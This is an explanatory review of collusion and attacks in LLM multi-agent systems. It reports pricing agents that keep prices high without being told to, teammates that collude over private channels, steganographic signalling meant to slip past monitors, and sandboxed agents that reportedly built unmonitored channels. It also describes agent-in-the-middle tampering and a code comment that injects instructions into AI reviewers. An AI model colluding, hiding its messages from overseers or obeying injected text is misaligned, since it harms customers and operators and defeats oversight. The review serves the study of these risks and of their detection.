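# Unintended coordination and attacks on communication topologies in LLM multi-agent systems

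## What is a communication topology, and what counts as collusion?

An LLM multi-agent system is a set of programs, each built around a large language model (LLM), that divide up a task and exchange messages while they work on it. The system's communication topology is the pattern of which agents can send messages to which others. Agents may coordinate through these connections toward an end that nobody running the system intended, such as when selling agents keep prices high or reviewing agents approve one another's bad work. An attacker who controls one agent, or the messages between two, can also use the connections to spread a false claim or a harmful instruction to the rest.

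The common risk categories come from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. It describes three ways a group of agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; in conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate; in collusion, agents cooperate where nobody wanted them to. The report adds seven risk factors that make these failures more likely. The two that concern topology most directly are network effects, where a small change in one agent or in the pattern of connections changes how the whole group behaves, and multi-agent security, which covers the new ways to attack that arise when agents work in a group. The report warns that the categories overlap. For example, an attacker can also abuse a link that lets two agents collude.

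### Agents, rounds and answers

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines an LLM agent by its loop, in which the model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the result, and repeats. Verbs such as "plan" and "collude" describe patterns in an agent's outputs and, as the report stresses, do not imply human-like understanding or intent.

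*RADAR* (2026), a paper on generating topologies automatically, lists four components of an agent in a team: a base model, a role, a state (what the agent has accumulated from earlier exchanges) and plug-in tools such as a web search or a code compiler. Agents with different roles can share a base model, so a team of five specialists may be one model given five sets of instructions.

Suppose five agents review a change to a website's password-reset page. Lead collects opinions, Logic checks that the code does what it claims, Testing writes and runs tests, Security looks for ways an intruder could get in, and Speed checks how the page behaves under load. They work in rounds. *Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest scheme, in which all agents act at once. Each reads the task, its own last response and memory, and the last responses of the agents linked to it, then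 writes a new response. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead has the agents act one after another, and each waits for all the agents upstream of it.

At the end, the system has to turn five responses into one answer. Shen and colleagues list the usual ways: a majority vote, one agent that decides, or the output of whichever agent comes last. The method determines how many agents have to go wrong to corrupt the result. A majority vote requires three of the five, but if a single agent decides, it is enough for that agent to go wrong.

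Some teams replace separate messages with a shared message pool that every agent can read and write to, but agents may not act on what is in it. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding team in which the reviewer asked for support for interrupted file transfers. The tester could see the request but wrote tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and the next review accepted them. This failure involved no collusion or attack. The tester was a faulty agent, which is one that makes errors whether or not anyone intends harm, and many multi-agent failures are of this kind.

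### The topology as a graph

Formally, the topology is a directed graph $G = (V, E)$: the nodes $V$ are the agents and the edges $E$ are the permitted message links. The adjacency matrix $A$ records the same thing as a grid of zeros and ones. In the convention of *MOC* (2026), a paper on how agents pass information on, $A_{ij} = 1$ means that information can flow from agent $i$ to agent $j$. (Some papers draw the arrow the other way, so a matrix may need flipping before anyone compares two of them.) If Lead exchanges messages with each of the other four, and those four have no links among themselves, the matrix looks like this, with senders in the rows and receivers in the columns:

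| | Lead | Logic | Testing | Security | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logic | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Testing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Security | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Speed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The matrix has eight ones, one for each directed link. The entry from Security to Logic is 0 because Security cannot write to Logic directly. Squaring the matrix counts two-step routes, and the same entry in $A^2$ is 1 because there is one such route, through Lead. In general, the number of steps a message needs from $i$ to $j$ is the smallest $k$ for which $(A^k)_{ij}$ is above zero.

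This arrangement is a star, and Lead is its hub, meaning that many other agents' messages pass through it. In a chain, the agents are linked in a line: Lead, Logic, Testing, Security, Speed. In a tree, Lead is at the top, Logic and Testing are below it, and Security and Speed are below Logic. In a complete graph, every agent can write to every other agent. The counts below are for five agents with links that run both ways, as in *Topology Matters*.

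| Shape | Directed links | Steps to reach everyone, from the best-placed agent | Steps to reach everyone, from the worst-placed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 8 | 2 (Testing) | 4 (Lead or Speed) |
| Star | 8 | 1 (Lead) | 2 (any other) |
| Tree | 8 | 2 (Lead or Logic) | 3 (Testing, Security or Speed) |
| Complete | 20 | 1 (any) | 1 (any) |

The number of links in a topology does not determine how fast a claim travels. Chain, star and tree all use $2(n-1)$ links for $n$ agents, but with five agents a message can take up to four steps in a chain and at most two in a star. Joining the ends of that chain into a ring adds two links and cuts the worst case from four steps to two. The complete graph needs $n(n-1)$ links, which is tolerable for five agents but comes to 2,450 for fifty, compared with 98 for a star.

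A shared pool behaves much like a complete graph, because every agent can read a post at the next step. A one-way chain of five agents has only four links, and nothing that Speed finds can travel back to Lead along them.

*G-Designer* (2024) classes the multi-agent programming systems ChatDev and MetaGPT as chains and Microsoft's AutoGen framework as a star. According to consultations that Reid and colleagues held in mid-2026, firms seldom connected agents on purpose. The main exception was coding products in which one agent hands sub-tasks to several workers in parallel. This is also a star, with the delegating agent as its hub.

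The graph in the design document may also omit links that exist. Reid and colleagues count any channel through which one agent affects another as a link, whether it is a message or a shared folder. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) mentions an incident in which OpenAI's sandboxed agents built unmonitored channels to one another.

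### Cooperation, coincidence, collusion and manipulation

When Security tells Lead that the new page lets any user reset anyone else's password, and Lead passes the warning on, the agents are coordinating as the operator wants. The system is built for coordination, so coordination alone is not a warning sign.

Agents can also act alike without coordinating. Two decisions become correlated only if information reaches both, but Hammond and colleagues point out that the information may come from a common cause and need not pass between the agents. Five agents with the same base model share its weaknesses, so they may all give the same wrong answer even if the adjacency matrix is all zeros.

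Hammond and colleagues define collusion as "unwanted cooperation between AI systems". It is usually called explicit if the parties communicate and tacit if each adapts to what it observes the others doing. In a third form, the parties use steganography to hide their communication inside innocuous text. The distinction between explicit and tacit collusion was developed for people, and Hammond and colleagues expect it to blur for agents whose communication may look nothing like ours.

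For teams that are supposed to share one goal, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, give a definition that an auditor can compute. Let $F_n$ score how well the team does the job it was set. A coalition, meaning a subset of at least two agents, is $\Delta$-collusive if its choices pull that score down by at least $\Delta$ from what the team would reach in normal operation:

$$F_n(\text{normal}) - F_n(\text{with the coalition's choices}) \ge \Delta$$

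Suppose the five reviewers normally stop ten serious faults a month, but stop only seven once three of them start covering for one another, a drop of three. The inequality would also hold if those three agents had merely become worse at their work, so the definition in words is needed to require that the members coordinate to steer the system away from its objective.

*Colosseum* models a colluding agent as if it were maximising $(1-\lambda)F_n + \lambda F_c$, where $F_c$ is the coalition's hidden objective and $\lambda$ is the weight on it. The auditor uses $\lambda$ to describe the agent's behaviour; the agent does not compute it. Collusion is unprompted if the instructions put no weight on a hidden objective ($\lambda = 0$ as specified) but the agent's behaviour shows some ($\lambda > 0$ as observed).

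Manipulation differs from collusion in that the goal comes from an outsider, who steers one or more agents toward it. The agents need not have any arrangement with each other.

All of this can produce the same log entry. For example, the five reviewers might approve the password-reset page by majority vote despite its security hole.

It could be a common cause. All five run on one model, that model fails to recognise this type of flaw, and the vote is 5–0. Cutting every link would change nothing. (A related failure does use the links: Reid and colleagues describe agents that drop a correct answer because the others seem to agree on a wrong one. That is conformity, and still no collusion, since no hidden end is in play.)

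It could also be collusion. Suppose the agents also submit their own code, and the operator ranks them by how much of it gets approved. Testing wrote the page. Logic and Security find the hole but still vote yes, and Testing's own vote makes three. The collusion is explicit if Testing had earlier sent them an offer to trade approvals. It is tacit if each agent had only read the record of past votes and come to approve the work of whoever approved its own, in which case there is no message to find. It is hidden if a stock phrase in an ordinary review comment stood for "I owe you one".

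An attacker may also have caused the approval. In one case, a comment in the submitted code addresses AI reviewers, and the agents treat it as an instruction. In another, the attacker intercepts messages from Security to Lead in the star and changes "reject" to "no objection". Lead relays the altered message in good faith, the other three agents drop the matter, and the change passes 4–1 with Security voting against.

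Using more varied models would help in the first case but do little in the others. Banning private messages would stop the explicit deal but not the tacit one.

### What the attacker controls and what the defender sees

Papers on attacks differ in what they assume the attacker controls. The weakest attacker controls only an input, such as a web page, a document, or the code under review. A stronger attacker controls one agent, which is then called compromised. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) distinguishes attacks that rewrite the agent's profile, making its role malicious, from attacks that leave the profile alone and rewrite the messages the agent sends. The strongest assumption, from distributed computing theory, is a Byzantine agent, which may behave arbitrarily, for example by telling Lead "reject" and Testing "approve".

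The attacker may instead control a link between agents. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (2025) describes an agent-in-the-middle that intercepts and alters one victim agent's messages without changing any of the agents in the system. Such tampering is easier than in older networks because agents' messages typically carry no cryptographic proof of who sent them, as *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The receiver judges a sender by the conversation and the role description, and an attacker can fake both with text.

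An attacker's power also depends on its position in the topology. An attacker who controls Lead in the star has access to all eight links. In the complete graph, the same attacker has access to eight of the twenty links, and the other agents can compare information without Lead seeing it.

A defender may see messages, actions or activations. Actions are what the agents do, such as voting, bidding, setting prices or calling tools. Activations are the internal numbers a model computes while producing text, and an activation probe is a small classifier trained to recognise, say, deception from them. Nakamura and colleagues argue that messages or actions alone give an incomplete picture, because agents can plan collusion in writing and never carry it out, or collude without discussing it openly. Activations might provide some of the missing evidence, but only to someone who runs the models. *Steganalysis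 of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) considers a marketplace where rival firms bring their own agents and a monitor cannot see those agents' weights, activations or private instructions.

The defender also does not know whom to suspect. Rose and colleagues treat the problem as a test of "no collusion" against "some subgroup colludes". A group of $n$ agents has $2^n - n - 1$ possible subgroups of two or more, which is 26 for the five reviewers and 1,013 for ten agents.

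### Measuring attacks and monitors

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of agents, in which the attacker achieves their goal. Papers define success differently, and percentages based on different definitions should not be ranked together. *To trust or not to trust* scores one attack by the share of queries that the system refuses to answer and others by the share of tasks it gets wrong. If an attack aims at refusals and the system refuses 10 of 40 tasks, the ASR is 25%. If the measure is wrong answers and the system gets 16 of 40 wrong, the ASR is 40%, but if it already got 6 wrong without the attack, the attack caused only 10 of those errors. If a paper counts agents, one false claim that convinces three of the four other reviewers gives an ASR of 75% in a single run.

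A monitor gives each conversation or agent a suspicion score. Its performance is usually summarized by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random colluding case scores higher than a random harmless one. Suppose a monitor gives two colluding conversations 0.9 and 0.5, and four harmless ones 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The colluding conversation scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

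An AUROC does not determine the threshold for raising an alarm. At a threshold of 0.45, this monitor catches both colluding conversations but also flags one in four harmless conversations, a false-alarm rate of 25%. (Statisticians call this the type I error rate, and the share of colluding conversations caught the power.) At a threshold of 0.8, the monitor raises no false alarms but misses one of the two colluding conversations.

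When collusion is rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if its false-alarm rate is low. If 10 of 1,010 conversations are collusive, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate might catch 9 of them but would also flag 50 of the 1,000 harmless ones. About five in six of its alarms would then be false.

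## Do pricing agents keep prices high without being told to?

Unprompted collusion is easiest to isolate in a market where the agents cannot message one another. The only thing that passes between two competing sellers is then the price each one posts, so any collusion between them must be tacit.

Economists had already simulated pricing by Q-learning agents, an older type of program that learns by trial and error how profitable each price is. They found that these agents can settle on high prices without communicating, but only after long and costly training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether language models, which are already trained, do the same. The results below come from the August 2026 revision of their paper, which they first released in January 2024.

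### The pricing game

Two firms sell similar products, and each leaves its pricing to its own agent. In each of 300 periods both agents set a price, customers respond, and the firms collect their profits. (Economists call this kind of price competition Bertrand competition.) The number of units that firm $i$ sells is

$$q_i = 100 \cdot \frac{e^{(a_i - p_i/\alpha)/\mu}}{\sum_j e^{(a_j - p_j/\alpha)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

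Here $a_i$ is the quality of the firm's product, which is 2 for both firms, and $a_0 = 0$ is the appeal of buying nothing. The parameter $\mu = 0.25$ measures how different the two products seem to customers. When $\mu$ is smaller, a small price cut wins over more customers. The parameter $\alpha$ only changes the currency unit. Fish and colleagues varied it in case a language model treats a price of 15 differently from a price of 1.50, and all prices below are divided by $\alpha$. Each unit costs 1 to make, so a firm's profit is $(p_i - 1)q_i$.

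Two prices serve as benchmarks. The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium of a single period: when both firms charge it, neither can earn more by changing its own price alone. The monopoly price is what one owner of both firms would charge. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, derives both from the demand formula. If each firm serves a share $s$ of the potential customers, then

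$$p^{N} = 1 + \frac{0.25}{1 - s}, \qquad p^{M} = 1 + \frac{0.25}{1 - 2s}$$

The monopoly price is higher because a customer who switches from one product to the other still buys from the same owner. Since $s$ depends on the price, both equations must be solved numerically, which gives a competitive price of about 1.47 and a monopoly price of about 1.92. Each firm earns 22.3 per period at the competitive price and 33.8 at the monopoly price.

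None of this is in the agents' prompts. In each period, an agent receives its unit cost, a price above which no customer would buy, and up to 100 periods of its own sales and profits and both firms' prices. It also receives the plans and insights it wrote in the previous period, because the model has no other memory. The prompt does not identify the competitor as a program.

Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, P1 and P2. Both make long-run profit the top priority and tell the agent to explore different strategies. P1 adds that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". P2 instead allows risky experiments and points out that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither prompt mentions collusion, retaliation or price wars.

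### How much one sentence changes the price

Fish and colleagues ran 21 markets with each prompt, and both firms in a market received the same prompt. They used GPT-4, the only one of five candidate models that reliably found the best price when it had no competitor. Over the last 50 periods, both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. P2 agents charged 1.69 on average, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices, and earned 28.6 per period. P1 agents charged substantially more, in some runs above the monopoly price, and their profits came close to the monopoly maximum.

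P2 includes the statement that lower prices sell more. This sentence lowered the agents' prices even though it gave the model no new information. Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents 20 times under each prompt whether lower prices sell more, and every answer was yes, including under P1.

Prices stayed high when demand fluctuated at random and when one firm had the better product. They also stayed high when a P1 agent faced a P2 agent, although the P2 agent charged less and earned more. A firm whose rival uses P1 has an incentive to use P2, even though the two firms together do best when both use P1.

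In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the P1 experiment with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 27.2. This model, two years newer, still priced well above the competitive level, though its profits were less than halfway to the monopoly maximum. Garra repeated both conditions with DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of P1 runs and 29% of P2 runs, and the average P2 price was below that level. P1 again led to higher prices than P2, but the finding that both prompts lead to high prices did not hold for this model.

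Sellers can also avoid competing by splitting a market between them. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) gives an early example, using Cournot competition, where firms choose quantities rather than prices. With several goods on sale, the agents came to specialise in different ones without being told to.

### How a threat can work without a message

Suppose both firms charge the monopoly price and earn 33.8 each. By the demand formula, a firm that cuts its price to about 1.66 earns 41.2 in that period, at its rival's expense. If the rival responds by charging the competitive price from then on, the firm that made the cut earns only 22.3 in every later period. Let $\delta$ be the value a firm puts on next period's profit relative to this period's. Keeping the price high is then worthwhile if

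$$\delta \ge \frac{\pi_{\text{cut}} - \pi_{\text{high}}}{\pi_{\text{cut}} - \pi_{\text{comp}}} = \frac{41.2 - 33.8}{41.2 - 22.3} \approx 0.39$$

A firm that values the next period at 39% or more of the present one is better off keeping its price unchanged. The firms don't have to announce the threat, because each can learn from past prices how the other reacts. In milder versions, a firm lowers its price for a few periods after a rival's cut (punishment) and raises it after a rival's increase (reward).

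To check for this, Fish and colleagues first searched the agents' written plans for mentions of a price war. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences mentioned one. Of these, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one, and about 60% of those 221 came from P1 agents.

That is weak evidence for a causal claim, so Fish and colleagues ran a second experiment. They reset finished runs to an early period, replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose its price again. Over 3,024 such restarts, the price was 0.039 higher on average than in the original run. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered the price by 0.038. Each restart also erased the agent's insights, which might have changed the price by itself, but this happened with both kinds of sentence, so it cannot explain why one raised the price and the other lowered it.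 What an agent writes about price wars therefore influences what it charges. The effect is small compared with the gap of 0.45 between the competitive and monopoly prices, and Fish and colleagues claim only that worries about price wars contribute to high prices.

The evidence that agents actually punish price cuts is weaker. Fish and colleagues estimated how closely an agent's price follows its own previous price and its competitor's. The coefficients were 0.48 and 0.10 under P1, and 0.28 and 0.02 under P2. If a competitor cuts its price by 0.10, a P1 agent's next price is therefore about 0.01 lower, and about half of that reduction carries over into each later period. The direction of this response fits a reward-and-punishment scheme, but the response seems too small to deter price cuts. By the demand formula, a firm that undercut the monopoly price would lose only about a third of its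 gain to such mild retaliation. If agents refrain from cutting prices out of caution, they must expect worse retaliation than they usually get. The difference between prompts is also uncertain, because when Garra ran the same regression on DeepSeek-V3.1, P2 agents responded more strongly to competitors than P1 agents did (0.17 compared with 0.08).

### What disrupts it

Fish and colleagues mostly paired agents that were near copies of each other. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used the same demand settings but made the sellers differ. Their agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model. The prompt stated the value of $\delta$, which was 0.95 for a patient agent and 0 for a short-sighted one. Each condition had ten runs. A run ended when all prices had stayed within 5% of one another for 100 periods,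 or after 1,000 periods if that never happened. Agents could meet this criterion whether or not their prices were high, and two short-sighted agents met it at 1.47.

Two patient agents settled at 1.80, 22% above the competitive price. When one of the two was short-sighted, the average price fell to 1.62, or 10% above the competitive price. When both were patient but one could not see its rival's past prices, the average was 1.58, or 7% above.

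Theory predicts both declines. The condition on $\delta$ has to hold for each seller, and a short-sighted seller fails it at any price above the competitive one. Missing data matters because a seller has less to fear from punishment if its rival may not notice the cut. If the rival notices with probability $\rho$, the threshold becomes

$$\delta \ge \frac{\pi_{\text{cut}} - \pi_{\text{high}}}{(\pi_{\text{cut}} - \pi_{\text{high}}) + \rho\,(\pi_{\text{high}} - \pi_{\text{comp}})}$$

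In the example above, a rival that notices only half of all cuts raises the threshold from 0.39 to 0.56.

Vague instructions about patience may not be enough to change prices. Fish and colleagues also told P2-style agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, without saying by how much, and the average price hardly moved (1.685 compared with 1.689).

A difference in model size had little effect on prices. When Keppo and colleagues paired the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one, prices ended 21% above the competitive level, although agreement took 458 periods on average instead of 195. In the run they describe in detail, the larger model held a fairly steady price and the smaller one gradually began to follow it.

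Pairing a language model with a Q-learning agent prevented the two from settling on a common price in all 20 runs, but prices still did not always return to the competitive level. In the final period, the lower of the two prices averaged 1.51 if the Q-learning agent had stopped learning and 1.58 if it was still learning. A price of 1.58 is 8% above the competitive price, slightly more than in the condition with unequal data, where the agents did reach agreement.

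The number of sellers has a less regular effect. Keppo and colleagues report that prices were 22% above the competitive level with two patient agents, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. Adding a third seller therefore made things worse for customers, and only the fourth and fifth brought prices down. But these percentages all use 1.47 as the benchmark, which is the competitive price for two sellers. With the same demand settings, more sellers mean a lower competitive price, so the increases for three, four and five sellers are understated. Solving the demand formula for each number of sellers gives these figures:

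| Patient sellers | Price reached | Reported increase | Competitive price for this many sellers | Increase over that price | Monopoly price for this many sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% | 1.92 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% | 2.05 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% | 2.10 |

Three agents charged exactly the monopoly price of 2.00, which may have been easier to agree on because it is a round number. Four agents kept their prices about as far above the competitive level as two did. Five agents never met the criterion for agreement, but even their lowest price in the final period, which the table shows, averaged 15% above the competitive level. "Fragility" describes the agreement between sellers better than the prices customers pay.

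Keppo and colleagues also ran some conditions five times with GPT-5-mini, a small closed model from OpenAI. Two patient agents charged 2.31 on average, far more than the monopoly price. The average fell only to 2.00 when the agents differed in patience and to 2.09 when they had unequal data, both still above the monopoly price. By the demand formula, sellers who both charge 2.31 earn about 24 each, hardly more than they would under competition. Two short-sighted agents charged 1.05, barely above cost, although either could have earned more right away by raising its price. So GPT-5-mini priced both above and below the theoretical benchmarks. Its high prices would hurt customers, but they look as much like poor pricing as like skilful collusion, and comparing price levels is not enough to tell which it is.

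### What happens when software writes the prompt

People wrote all of these prompts, but firms may let software repeatedly rewrite an agent's instructions to raise profits. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) simulated this with GPT-5.2. Two agents with identical instructions competed in four markets for 30 periods each. A second model then read the records and revised the shared instructions, and the process ran for three rounds. The second model was told to write only general advice, with no specific prices, so that the instructions could not become a hidden way to agree on a price.

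Total profit did not change significantly, but prices fluctuated less and the agents divided the profit differently, with each earning closer to what it would under joint monopoly pricing ($p = 0.03$ for the third round compared with the start). The pattern also held in four markets that were new to the revising model. The final instructions advised agents to think in terms of the gap to the competitor's price, avoid matching it exactly, and stop experimenting once they had found a profitable range. An earlier round had recommended raising prices when competitors did.

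None of this advice mentions collusion, so searching the prompt for the word would not flag it. But the set-up favours coordination more than a market of independent firms does. Both sellers used the same instructions, and the model that revised them had access to both sellers' records and was meant to raise their combined profit. The closest real equivalent would be two competitors that buy their pricing agent from one supplier, which tunes it on data from both. The experiment does not show whether firms that tune their prompts separately would get the same result.

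### Same model, different deployment

The settings around a model can matter as much as the prompt. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market in which the products are identical and every customer buys from the cheapest seller. The competitive price is then close to cost. Most conventional learning algorithms end up there: after ten million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings that did not involve a method called UCB had reached the competitive region. (UCB, which favours options it has tried less often, was the main exception and kept prices near the ceiling when it played against itself.)

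Language-model agents that chose one price each period, from a raw history that included the rival's prices, kept prices high even in this market. In another deployment, the model received only a summary of past results and, every 25 periods, wrote a set of probabilities from which a program drew the prices. This is cheaper because it needs fewer calls to the model, and two such agents moved toward the competitive price. The deployments differ in several ways, so we cannot tell from this comparison which difference matters. It does mean that an auditor who inspects only the model and the prompt can miss what determines the price.

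Mixed markets produced a pattern that Bichler and colleagues call "anchor-and-harvest". One agent holds a high price, its competitor learns to charge somewhat less, and the first agent occasionally makes a brief price cut to win back customers. Both sellers' prices can stay above cost without ever converging, so a test that requires convergence would miss this pattern. Bichler and colleagues avoid the term "algorithmic collusion" because of what collusion means in competition law.

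### Which countermeasures lowered prices

Garra tried three interventions on DeepSeek-V3.1 agents, with seven runs for each combination of intervention and prompt. One added a warning to the prompt that the market was being monitored. Another simulated expected damages, by reducing each firm's profit according to

$$\tilde{\pi}_{i,t} = \pi_{i,t} - \phi_t X_{i,t}$$

where $X_{i,t}$ is the overcharge that firm $i$ has built up and $\phi_t$ is the probability of detection, which depends on how far prices exceed the competitive level. The agents did not know about this rule and saw only the reduced profit. The last intervention added a third seller that drew its prices at random from around 1.47. The results for P1, the prompt with the higher prices, were as follows. The index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

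| Intervention | Average price | Index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 0.569 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.582 | 0.242 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages | 1.508 | 0.080 | 3 of 7 |
| Random third seller | 1.325 | −0.367 | 0 of 7 |

The competitive price for the last row is 1.38, because the third seller changes the market. That row is also the hardest to interpret, because a new competitor takes customers from the other two sellers whether or not they were colluding, so part of the price drop is ordinary competition. Expected damages target high prices more directly, but Garra's simulated regulator calculates them from the exact competitive price, which a real authority would have to estimate. The ranking is tentative because each condition had only seven runs.

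A stronger instruction can have a much larger effect than Garra's warning. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how, two patient agents lowered their average price from 2.31 to 1.04. That is far below the competitive price and just above cost, so the firms would make almost no profit. Keppo and colleagues note that firms may have little incentive to add such an instruction and regulators may have no way to verify it.

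### From simulated markets to real ones

Companies including Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, have begun to use generative AI for pricing, according to Fish and colleagues. But Keppo and colleagues say such deployments are too recent to have produced public data on a useful scale, and the evidence comes from simulations. These show that language models can keep prices high without being told to, but not how often this happens in practice or what it costs customers.

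In the simulations, demand follows a formula that barely changes, a few sellers compete for hundreds of periods, and no manager overrides a price. The nearest field evidence concerns older pricing software rather than language models. Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations and, as Keppo and colleagues report, found that margins rose only where all local competitors had adopted algorithmic pricing. That fits the finding that differences between sellers hinder coordination.

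Real markets could also be worse than the simulated ones. Fish and colleagues deliberately let the agents communicate only through prices. They cite a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, in which the models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude.

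## Do agents on the same team collude when they get a private channel?

Unlike rival sellers, who are meant to pursue separate profits, agents on the same team share an objective, so a subgroup that puts its own interests first departs from the task the operator set. Nakamura and colleagues tested whether agents do this by giving two randomly chosen teammates a private channel. They compared the agents' actions and text with those from runs in which everyone shared one public channel.

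### A team task with a measurable loss

The tasks are distributed constraint optimisation problems (DCOPs). In a DCOP, each decision belongs to exactly one agent, which picks from a fixed list of options. The team's objective adds up several scoring functions, each of which depends on some of the decisions:

$$F_n(x) = \sum_k f_k(x_{S_k})$$

Here $x$ is the full set of decisions and $x_{S_k}$ is the part that $f_k$ depends on. The agents talk for several rounds and commit to their decisions, and then the task ends. Because nothing happens after that, an auditor can calculate what the team would have scored with different decisions without rerunning the conversation.

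Nakamura and colleagues used three such tasks: dividing up software tickets, moving patients and supplies between hospitals, and scheduling meetings. In the ticket task, each agent takes at most one ticket, and only that agent knows how well each ticket suits its skills. The team loses points if two agents take the same ticket.

Suppose Logic, Testing and Security from the review team have four tickets to choose from. Each choice adds the points below to the team's score, but two agents that pick the same ticket add nothing.

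| | Login | Search | Export | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Testing | 1 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Security | 9 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The team does best if Security takes login, Logic takes search and Testing takes export, for a total of 17 points. Logic and Testing earn 8 of those. Suppose these two privately agree that Logic will claim login and Testing will claim search, and they publicly recommend export to Security. If Security follows the advice, the total is 6 + 6 + 1 = 13. The coalition gains 4 points and Security loses 8, so the team loses 4. This loss is the team's overall regret, the $\Delta$ in the definition of collusion.

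If $F_c$ is the coalition's own points, a coalition maximizing the mixed objective $(1-\lambda)F_n + \lambda F_c$ would prefer the collusive allocation when $\lambda$ exceeds one half. The honest allocation scores $17(1-\lambda) + 8\lambda = 17 - 9\lambda$, and the collusive one scores $13(1-\lambda) + 12\lambda = 13 - \lambda$.

To see who benefits, Nakamura and colleagues also calculate a regret for each agent, which is the number of points $r_i$ it could have gained by changing only its own choice:

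$$\delta_i = \max_{x_i} r_i(x_i, x_{-i}) - r_i(x)$$

Logic and Testing have their best tickets, so their regret is 0. Security could have earned 3 from the manual instead of 1 from export, so its regret is 2. The coalition advantage is the outsiders' average regret minus the coalition's average regret, or 2 − 0 = 2.

Coalition advantage does not always reflect harm. If Security had ignored the advice and taken the manual, it would have had no better option left, so its regret and the coalition advantage would both be 0. The team would still have scored 15 instead of 17, and Security would have scored 3 instead of 9. An auditor therefore also needs the team's total score.

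GPT-5.4 scores the messages separately, rating each conversation from 0 to 5. The score is averaged over three prompts, which cover collusion in general, tampering with others' decisions, and plans to deceive or manipulate. Three people also rated 36 transcripts to check the judge. On the general prompt, the judge agreed with the human consensus about as well as a single human rater did (rank correlations of 0.63 and 0.67). On the tampering prompt, its agreement was lower than a single rater's (0.42 against 0.66), although the sample was too small to rule out chance.

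### What changed in nineteen models

In the main test, the agents had no instructions to collude. Their task prompt was the same as in the control runs and did not present the private channel as different from the public one. In a second condition, a prompt told the two agents that they belonged to a secret coalition and should maximise its joint reward. Nakamura and colleagues counted how many models showed an increase in each measure over the control runs.

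| | Coalition advantage rose | Judge score rose by at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Private channel, no collusive prompt | 11 of 19 (57.89%) | 2 of 19 (10.53%) |
| Private channel and collusive prompt | 15 of 19 (78.95%) | 15 of 19 (78.95%) |

A rise in 11 of 19 models is weak evidence that the channel had an effect. If it had none and each model's advantage was equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more models would show a rise about 32% of the time. With the collusive prompt, 15 models showed a rise. Chance alone would produce 15 or more only about 1% of the time, so the prompt probably did change what agents did.

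Significance tests in the paper's appendix are consistent with this. Nakamura and colleagues compared each model with itself on the same ten random seeds, with and without the channel. Without a collusive prompt, coalition advantage rose by 0.31 on average (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19), so the data are compatible with no effect or a small decrease. The judge score rose by 0.51 (0.35 to 0.71). The private channel therefore reliably changed what the agents wrote, but there is no reliable evidence that it changed who benefited.

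The paper's two descriptions of this result are hard to reconcile. According to the main text, agents without a collusive prompt show more hidden collusion, meaning collusive actions without collusive talk. According to the appendix, whose account the tests support, unprompted collusion occurs primarily in communication.

Even the change in messages may be fairly innocent. The average score rose by half a point on the judge's general scale, where a 2 means mild coordination "that could be normal cooperation". In the paper's example of unprompted collusion, one agent tells its partner which task it is claiming, suggests another for the partner, and proposes that they avoid duplicates. The operator would want them to do this, although the other agents cannot see the exchange. A model's style may also affect its score. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote tersely and its judge score did not change, while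 models with higher scores, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, were wordier and coordinated more readily.

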